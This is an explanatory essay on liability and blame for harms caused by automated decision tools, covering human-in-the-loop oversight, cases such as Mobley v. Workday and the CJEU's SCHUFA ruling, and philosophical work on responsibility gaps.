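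The word "cannot" is the weak point in Green's claim, because his evidence predates 2022 and he acknowledges an exception. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. But his argument against the agencies needs only the more modest point that nobody should assume human review works without testing it, which the Allegheny result does not contradict.

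### Formal and real authority

A user has *formal authority* if the rules allow her to overrule a recommendation. She has *real authority* if she can do so in practice, meaning she has the time and information to judge the case and will not suffer for disagreeing.

Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, recounts an example from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. The airport staff were there to help but had only two seats, which went to the first two names on the list regardless of anyone's circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop had become a mere spokesperson for the algorithm.

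The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve false assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two are that the technology will only encounter the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three are that the people overseeing it know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The other seven concern how people and machines work together, and include the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, and that human review can make up for a poor tool.

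Another of the seven is that users have adequate means to override the system. The EDPS's example is a program that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff could in theory have stopped the automated notices, but managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

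Users can also lose influence before the final decision. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters. Most said they made the final decision, but AI often wrote the job criteria, interview questions and summaries they based it on. One recruiter felt in control because "I am still the responsible one", but her work gave little basis for that feeling, since she said she could "almost blindly" pass on the candidates an AI agent had approved.

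Lawmakers have mostly dealt with formal authority, because it is easier to write into a statute. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) reviews recent US bills and finds that the weakest require little more than a human presence. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, went further and proposed "unimpeded authority" for workers to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have protected workers' real authority by banning performance measures that might pressure them into accepting the model's advice, but that clause was dropped.

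### Why responsibility moves up to the organisation

Holders of this view argue that if blame requires control and knowledge, much of it belongs to the deployer, which chose the tool, set the workload and decided how much trouble a person would face for overriding a recommendation.

That last choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the recruiter can approve a recommendation with one click but must spend 15 minutes writing a justification to overrule one. Overruling the tool for 18 rejected applicants from group B, enough to bring its results up to the four-fifths mark, would take her four and a half hours. Some agencies require both a written justification and a supervisor's approval. These requirements may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but they also make it easier to agree with the tool than to overrule it, so the organisation should expect its staff to agree.

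*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a related dilemma: restricting what the reviewer can do may make decisions safer, but it undermines the main reason for having a responsible person there. An organisation may be right to restrict its staff in this way, but it should then accept more of the responsibility.

Several writers made this case in 2026. The attorney Arthur Sidney, in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, argues that oversight begins with the decision to buy a tool and that someone must have the power to suspend it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, says the quality of oversight depends on the reviewer, the software and the people around the reviewer. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks rather than just giving advice, may become "liability sponges". They note that a pause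 button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

Montgomery adds that organisations sometimes say the system decided and sometimes say a person did, depending on which answer does them less harm. Blaming the user also tends to end the inquiry too early. An employer can dismiss the recruiter and give her successor the same tool, deadline and form.

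However, moving responsibility up to the organisation does not solve the problem of many hands. A manager who set the deadline may have been following someone else's target.

### Users who are not scapegoats

Some users are fairly blamed because they have the time and authority to act but ignore clear warning signs. The Detroit detective is a plausible example, because the match was visibly wrong and the police had nothing else against the man they arrested. Some of the recruiters in the study by Surati and colleagues could also have done more. One said that full interview transcripts were available but that people very rarely checked the AI's summaries against them.

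Green's own evidence about judges also counts against this view. He reports that US judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This supports his claim that human review can make outcomes worse. But a judge who overrules the software to detain someone plainly has real authority, and is hardly taking the blame for what others control.

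Distinguishing such users from scapegoats requires asking whether the user could have overruled the recommendation without serious consequences for herself, whether she had the time and information to check it, and whether something in the case should have made a reasonable person doubt it. The answers depend partly on training and seniority, since a consultant can notice and resist things that a new call-centre employee can't.

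The answers may differ from one decision to another. Suppose the recruiter has a quiet afternoon, and the tool rejects an excellent applicant who has taken a career break. She notices and could change the result with one click, but doesn't bother. She is to blame for that rejection, but still not for the gap between group A and group B, which she had no way of seeing. Someone who can't overrule the tool may also have a duty to report a doubt, though it is harder to say how much she should risk if her manager punishes dissent.

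Even when the user is at fault, others can share the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone. She was badly at fault, but the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Because users can be at fault too, protecting all of them from liability could go too far. California's AB 2575 proposed to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. If such a law made no exception for carelessness, it would protect a nurse who ignored an obvious error along with one who had no chance to catch it.

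Statistics on how often users agree with a tool can't show whether they are rubber-stamping its recommendations or the tool is usually right. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Records of how long the officers spent on each case and what happened to those who disagreed would help explain that figure, and the police force is better placed than any individual officer to keep them.

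## The view that the tool's maker should share or carry the liability

Supporters of maker liability point out that the company that built a hiring tool can see what the model learned and how it weighs an application. An employer usually can't, although it can count whom the tool recommends. Supporters also note that one maker's mistake can affect applicants at thousands of employers.

### What the maker knows and how far its tool reaches

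In the hiring example, a version of the tool that ignored career breaks was much fairer to group B. An employer could ask for such a version, but the maker would have to build it and may be the only one who knows it is possible.

The maker may also be the only party that could notice the problem. Suppose 500 employers use the original tool, each to fill one job with 20 applicants from each group. On average, it recommends six people from group A and three from group B for each job. A gap of three people could easily be chance, so no single employer has much reason to worry. But across all 500 employers, the tool recommends 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants from group A and 1,500 of the 10,000 from group B, a gap far too large to be chance. The maker could add up these results if its contracts let it see them, and then correct the model once for everybody.

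The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fault inside the model, that is usually the maker. The argument is stronger when the maker treats the model as a trade secret, because it can't easily complain that customers should have found the fault if it wouldn't let them examine the model.

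The argument is weaker for choices the customer makes. An employer may set the cut-off score, demand an unnecessary licence or supply its own skewed personnel files for training. It also knows the job better than the maker does. A typing test may suit a court reporter but be pointless for a warehouse worker, and its maker can't control who has to take it. The maker's knowledge is therefore a good reason for it to share the liability, but not to carry all of it.

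### *Mobley v. Workday* and the agency theory

In court, the dispute has mostly been about who made the decision. The leading US case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to his amended complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he said required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

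Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, but the federal laws he relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was only a software vendor. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint because it did not show that Workday fell into any category the laws cover, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She allowed him to amend it.

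Mobley's second attempt partly succeeded. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a software maker can be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tools. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is one of those tasks, whether a person or a program does it. She compared Workday to a pension administrator that a court had held liable in 1982 for using life-expectancy tables that gave women smaller payments. She thought it would be strange if the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculations.

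Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed, then, that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

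The theory does not cover all software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin distinguished Workday's tools because, according to the complaint, they recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

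The ruling also means that a tool's maker may have to pay damages under Title VII and the federal age discrimination law when the recruiter who clicked "reject" does not. In 1993, the appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under these laws. The laws exempt small employers, so the court found it inconceivable that Congress meant individual employees to pay. Lin saw no reason to extend the same protection to Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources and, as far as the complaint showed, was not under its customers' tight control.

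Mobley lost on two other points. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know its tool has unequal effects without intending them. That left disparate impact, the doctrine federal agencies have since largely abandoned. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting the agency theory, according to the law firm Seyfarth, but Mobley can continue without the EEOC's help.

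At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not decide whether Workday's tools are biased. Lin found that more than 100 rejections were enough to make the claim plausible, but they would be weak proof at trial. If each application had a 2% chance of getting past the first screening, about one in eight people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, even without discrimination.

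### From one applicant to thousands

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a *collective action*, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The main question was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Lin thought evidence common to all of them could answer it, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In July she extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

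Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," HR Dive reported. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employers rejected, through Workday's software, about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The figure doesn't show how many of those applications an AI feature scored.

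Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can raise the argument again after a final judgment, so the age claims could still fail on appeal even if the plaintiffs prove them.

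The June 22, 2026 ruling extended the case against Workday. By then three more plaintiffs had joined, and the claims included sex discrimination and breaches of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the California law should not protect people who lived outside the state and applied for jobs outside it. Lin disagreed because the company allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable under the state law for what it does on an employer's behalf. An applicant may therefore have a claim against the maker without first proving one against each employer.

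In the same ruling, Lin allowed a disability claim based on indirect signs of illness. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as another example. Workday answers that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", but employment history is a qualification that can also reveal illness. Lin dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

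### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", that customers keep full control of hiring, and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

The plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, a request that Dayton's BIN 1340 covered in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday made its fullest defence on November 10, 2026, when it opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if a customer switches them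 on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It argues that because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

This objection is serious, because an employer that switched on a ranking feature but still read every application has delegated much less of the decision than one that let the software send rejections. But Workday's marketing is hard to reconcile with its defence. According to the complaint, Workday advertised on its website that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". A customer that bought the software for that purpose probably did not want its staff to repeat the work.

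Workday also says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, the features can't have caused many of their rejections. But most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI, so the comparison can't show whether the features made older applicants fail more often. That would require the success rates of older and younger applicants.

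The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such figures. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The company's standard contract says the customer owns that data, so the court held that Workday did not control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs may therefore have to seek it from one employer after another. In November, Workday pointed out that their expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

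The same order protected Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the test data fell under attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. This rule is reasonable in that a company might never run a test if it feared having to give every bad result to its opponents. But the rule undermines the argument from the maker's knowledge, because the maker may well know more than anyone else about how its tool treats different groups and still not have to tell the applicants who are suing it.

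Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that if she breaks up the collective, people who joined would have to sue individually. Few are likely to do so, because a lawyer and a statistical expert can easily cost more than one applicant could win. Hardly anyone might then be able to afford to use the theory that Workday is liable as an agent, even if it remains legally sound.

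### When the landlord sets the rules

Makers have a better defence if their customers write the criteria. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a bigger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, turned him down because of a report from CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's screening program. The report showed only "Record(s) Found". The leasing staff could not tell her what the record was and sent her to CoreLogic for the report, according to *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (US District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023).

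Months later she learned it was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which authorities there then withdrew. WinnResidential told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic said the landlord made the decisions. Ten days after the commission's hearing, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. It also settled with his mother.

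She and a fair housing group also sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening by criminal record has a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. They lost at trial in 2023 because the judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. Law360's *Tenant Screener Can Be Liable Under FHA, Feds Tell 2nd Circ* (2023) reports that the federal government, which still supported such claims at the time, told the appeals court that the judge's ruling was wrong.

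The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in part. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), it held that the Act can apply to companies that are not landlords, but that the plaintiff must show that the company directly caused the refusal, not just that it could have foreseen one. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look. CrimSAFE's default setting let every user see the full record, but WinnResidential had hidden the details from its leasing staff because its executives worried that commissions would influence them. The court concluded that WinnResidential's own choices had led to the refusal. It dismissed the fair housing group's claim on the separate ground that the group had suffered no injury of its own.

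As the court described it, CrimSAFE is more like the spreadsheet in Lin's ruling than like Workday's tools. The landlord wrote the rule and the software looked for matches. The court left some room for a different outcome when the customer merely passes on somebody else's judgement, which might include the output of a model with its own hidden criteria. But the court also stressed that the landlord made the final decision, and makers of more sophisticated tools are likely to cite that point.

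*Louis v. SafeRent*, a Massachusetts case, involved a tool of that kind. Mary Louis, a Black woman, had a housing voucher that would have paid most of her rent, but a landlord refused her because of a low score from the screening company SafeRent. The company's model relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which the plaintiffs argued disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants. In 2023 a federal judge allowed their Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent to proceed. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside body had validated the score. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether SafeRent had caused the refusals, but the company could change its scoring for landlords across the country at once, which fits the argument from reach.

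The two lines of cases also arise under different laws. The employment statutes mention agents, so a plaintiff can base a claim on the task the employer handed over, while Arroyo had to show what directly caused the refusal. A judge could therefore accept both the reasoning in *CoreLogic* and the agency theory in *Mobley*.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law has gone further than the US courts in treating a maker's output as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, they can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. The law firm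 Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban in principle, so people don't have to invoke it first.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said the rest was a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only gave them information.

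According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the hard question was whether a score could be a "decision". Nobody seriously disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically or that refusing a loan has a significant effect. The Court held that a score can be a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

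Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes the Court's main concern, which was a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a bank could have an employee approve it and say it was not fully automated, and SCHUFA could say its fully automated score was not a decision. The applicant would then have no protection under Article 22 from either. She would also struggle to get an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Lin had much the same worry about the vendor that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges, though under a different law.

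The judgment does not make every score unlawful. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether an exception applied. Oddly, SCHUFA's legal duties depend on what its customers do. It is making decisions if lenders follow its scores almost automatically, but it may not be if they weigh the scores carefully against other evidence. A maker would therefore have a reason to find out how its customers use its scores, and perhaps to discourage them from following the scores without question.

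Article 22 doesn't prohibit bias as such, and even an unbiased score can violate it. It mainly gives a person who suspects bias a way to get information and a human review. The Court strengthened the access to information in a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. It held that a person is entitled to a real explanation of how the company used her data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

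Two job seekers are trying to get similar access in the United States. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, they argue that the reports the hiring software company Eightfold compiles on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If so, applicants would have the right to learn about the reports, see them and correct mistakes. The suit does not allege discrimination, so the plaintiffs don't need to prove a disparity between groups, but it could help people who do want to prove one. According to Claims Journal, experts say lawsuits over AI hiring tools are rare partly because applicants don't know that employers use them.

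### Does the maker's liability replace the deployer's?

A maker's liability generally adds to the deployer's. Lin's 2024 ruling began from the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, and nothing in the agency theory releases them. According to Mills, a Connecticut law has explicitly barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An applicant may be able to sue both the maker and the employer, although she can't collect the same lost wages twice.

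Shared liability gives the maker more reason not to sell a faulty model to the next customer, and gives employers more reason to check their own results. But each may spend its effort on blaming the other, and who finally bears the cost then depends largely on their contract.

An *indemnity clause* is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A vendor with a strong bargaining position can require its customer to indemnify it against claims by applicants, and can also limit its own liability. Suppose an employer pays $50,000 a year for a screening tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the employer has to pay rejected applicants $2 million because the model was biased, it can recover at most $50,000 from the vendor. If the applicants sue the vendor instead, an indemnity clause could require the employer to cover the vendor's losses.

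An employer without a favourable contract may have no way to recover money from the tool's maker. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that owed money to women it had underpaid wanted its unions to contribute, because they had negotiated the pay agreements. The Supreme Court held that Title VII gives an employer no right to make others share the cost.

Courts do not always enforce indemnities. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a developer recover its losses from the architect after building flats that were not accessible to disabled people. The court reasoned that an owner that could pass on the whole cost of breaking the Fair Housing Act would have less reason to obey it. The same reasoning could stop a software maker from passing all of its liability to a landlord or employer, though how far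 it applies to hiring tools is not settled.

None of these contracts bind the applicant, who never signed them. They matter most to small employers, which usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms. A large employer can insist on test results, access to its data and a promise that the vendor will pay if the model is at fault.

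## The view that sometimes nobody deserves the blame

A court can order an employer or a software company to compensate people harmed by a biased tool without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody did, so nobody meets the conditions for blame, which leaves a responsibility gap.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from how people usually assign responsibility for products. They hold a man responsible if he uses a candle properly and burns his house down, but hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that a user has control over a product because he knows from its instructions, written or simply understood, what it will do. If it does something else, he has lost that control, and the manufacturer must answer for the result.

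A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts adjust themselves to the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve on average, but it could not have predicted what the lifts would do that day. It also could not have removed the risk, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The building's staff can't supervise a large group of lifts in real time either. Matthias thinks society will never give up such machines, so it will have to find a way to deal with harms for which no one is responsible.

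Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose one of them does something that would normally count as a war crime. Its designers built it to make its own choices, the commander could not control those choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. By the same reasoning, an employer would refuse to buy a hiring tool until it knew who would answer for the tool's mistakes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Companies have hierarchies too, but it is often less clear who approved what.

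In the hiring example, the maker never wrote a rule against people with career breaks and could not find one by inspecting the finished model. The recruiter knew even less, so it seems that neither is to blame.

But the argument fits hiring less well than lifts. If a screening tool doesn't change between updates, it will score an application the same way in use as it did in testing. Matthias also sets aside statistical knowledge, because he says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. But bias is a statistical fact. The maker could not have said which members of group B would lose out, but a test could have shown that the tool recommended them half as often. Matthias accepts that engineers can test a neural network with sample cases even though they can't read what it has learned. His argument may excuse the maker for not foreseeing a particular rejection,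 but not for missing a gap of that size.

### Gaps in more than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They call Matthias's problem a *culpability gap* and describe three others. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to those affected, like a doctor who cannot say why a program reached its diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* is a similar failure in government, where officials owe the public an explanation but programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, now make many of the choices. An *active responsibility gap* opens when people who build or use AI do not think it is their job to prevent future harm, or lack the skill or motivation to prevent it.

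An organisation can have one of these gaps without the others. The recruiter may be blameless but still unable to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her. A product manager at the software company may believe that fairness is the customer's problem. The employer could close much of its active responsibility gap now by making a named person check the selection rates every month, which would probably prevent more harm than a long argument about blame.

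*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that also identifies a *compensation gap*, in which nobody has to pay for the harm. US disparate-impact law can close this gap by requiring an employer to pay lost wages without proof that it intended to discriminate.

A culpability gap can do damage even when someone pays compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people with a legitimate excuse have less reason to be careful, and that victims with nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat. The scapegoat is likely to be the person in the moral crumple zone, the human operator who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

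### Errors that no reasonable user would catch

The same problem arises in negligence law, where it decides whether an injured person is compensated. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a defendant is not liable if no amount of care would have prevented the harm. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that AI will often put users in this position. His main examples come from medicine, finance, data security and driving, because employment mostly falls outside negligence law.

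Selbst distinguishes tools that copy a human ability from tools that exceed it. A person can check a program that identifies dogs and buses by looking for herself. But hospitals buy diagnostic software to find patterns that doctors miss. If it suggests a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, she may have no good basis for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. A court can then judge only the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, the court can't call the doctor careless for missing an error that no human could detect.

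Users also miss errors they could in principle recognise. Some hospital systems warn of dangerous drug combinations so often that doctors start to ignore the warnings. A court must then either excuse the lapse or demand more attention than an average doctor can sustain.

Selbst worries that AI could reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims worse off. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 cancer screenings, and a new tool cuts this to 50. Because machines and people make different mistakes, those 50 may be almost entirely different patients from the original 100. Some of the original 100 could have sued a careless doctor, but the 50 may have nobody to sue.

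Bias makes it harder to hold anyone liable. Selbst imagines a tool that is much better than doctors at diagnosing a condition in men but only slightly better in women. The maker has published only its overall accuracy. A doctor relies on the tool and misses the condition in a woman, who dies. If the doctor had missed it without the tool, and a reasonable doctor would have caught it, this would be ordinary malpractice. With the tool, the family may get no compensation, because using it was reasonable and negligence law contains no duty to spread the benefits of a technology fairly.

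He accepts that people can spot some errors. Researchers once found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they sought help early and received emergency treatment. The model was built so that people could inspect it, and any doctor could see that the conclusion made no medical sense. A doctor who failed to overrule it might well be negligent. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.

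Other lawyers have more faith in negligence. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), MacKenzie, a retired judge, suggests that the existing principles of negligence may be enough. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty of care step by step to cover some economic and emotional injuries caused by large general-purpose models. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability away from the people who supervise AI and towards those who made the important choices beforehand.

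### Tracing the blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who cannot control his car when he hits someone is still to blame, because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*, and it is the most common reply to Matthias. He concedes part of it when he writes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

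Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works well against an employer that bought its hiring tool based on a brochure. The employer chose not to test the tool on old applications, and it could have foreseen that an untested tool might be unfair. The blame belongs to whoever approved the purchase, not to the recruiter, who made no such earlier choice.

A more careful employer is harder to blame. Suppose it tested the tool on 40 old applications, 20 from each group. If the tool's true rates are 30% for group A and 15% for group B, about one such test in six would show group B doing at least as well as group A, so the employer could have tested in good faith and found no sign of bias. It could fairly be criticised for running such a small test, though a small business might not know how many applications it needed. Once it has used the tool on 400 real applicants, it has better evidence, and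 any blame would then be for not looking at it.

Tracing also leaves unclear what the employer is to blame for. If two companies each buy an untested tool, and one tool turns out to be fair and the other biased, the companies were equally careless and differ only in luck. It is easy to blame both for taking the risk, but less obvious that the unlucky company deserves extra blame for each applicant rejected because of the bias. Liability doesn't have this difficulty, because only the unlucky company has anyone to compensate.

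Danaher summarises a variation by Sven Nyholm, in which people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they are for human subordinates, even if they don't control each action. This responsibility does not depend on a single earlier choice. The account fits the employer, which can change or withdraw the tool at any time, better than the recruiter, who supervises it only in name.

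### What a recruiter should have known

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. A surgeon who has not read about a new drug's side effects can't use his ignorance of them as an excuse. The recruiter's excuse therefore depends on what she could reasonably have found out.

She can ask whether anyone has tested the tool for this kind of job, whether the results differed between groups, and whom to tell if a recommendation looks wrong. She can read any reasons the screen gives, and open a few of the rejected applications to see whether they include people she would have interviewed. None of this takes special training, although her employer has to give her the time. But she can't discover what the model learned from the personnel files. She also can't reliably count the two groups, because applications often don't state a person's race and a name is poor evidence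 of it.

Suppose she asks, and her manager tells her that the vendor has tested the tool. Unless she has grounds to doubt him, she has done about as much as her job allows, and she isn't to blame for what she still doesn't know. Her manager can get all 400 results, so if he repeated the vendor's assurance without asking for the figures, he is a much better candidate for blame.

The reason displayed on the screen can change whether the user is to blame. If the screen showed that the tool had marked an applicant down for being a woman, she would have no excuse for approving the rejection. Ordinary people seem to agree. In one experiment by Lima and colleagues, participants blamed both makers and users more when a system gave a plainly discriminatory reason, such as race or sex. "Gap in employment" is harder because it sounds legitimate, and only someone who thinks about who takes career breaks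 will see the problem. An experienced recruiter should perhaps think of it, but a temp in her first week might not.

Some philosophers would excuse the manager too. Gideon Rosen has argued that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from the person knowingly neglecting a duty. On this view, a manager who never thought to check would be blameless, and there would be cases where nobody is to blame even in companies with excellent records. One objection is that failing to think of something can itself show too little concern for the people it affects. Few people would entirely excuse parents who forget to collect their child from school, even though the parents did not decide to neglect her.

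### Answers and repair without a culprit

Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody can owe the applicant an explanation and a remedy. The employer can tell her that it used a tool, what the tool was meant to measure and what it has since discovered. It can also reconsider her application, pay her for what she lost and stop using the career-break feature. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see being asked for one's reasons as a normal part of living with other people, and one that also makes people more careful.

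Selbst similarly thinks that if society decides AI is too useful to give up, it will probably need ways to compensate victims that do not depend on finding fault, such as strict liability or broad insurance. Matthias noted earlier that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Some proposals would hold the machine itself responsible. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) sets out five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that might apply to learning machines. According to Danaher's summary, Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like companies and other group agents. This would achieve little by itself for a rejected applicant, because a screening program has no money to pay her and feels no remorse. A person or a company would still have to compensate her and express regret.

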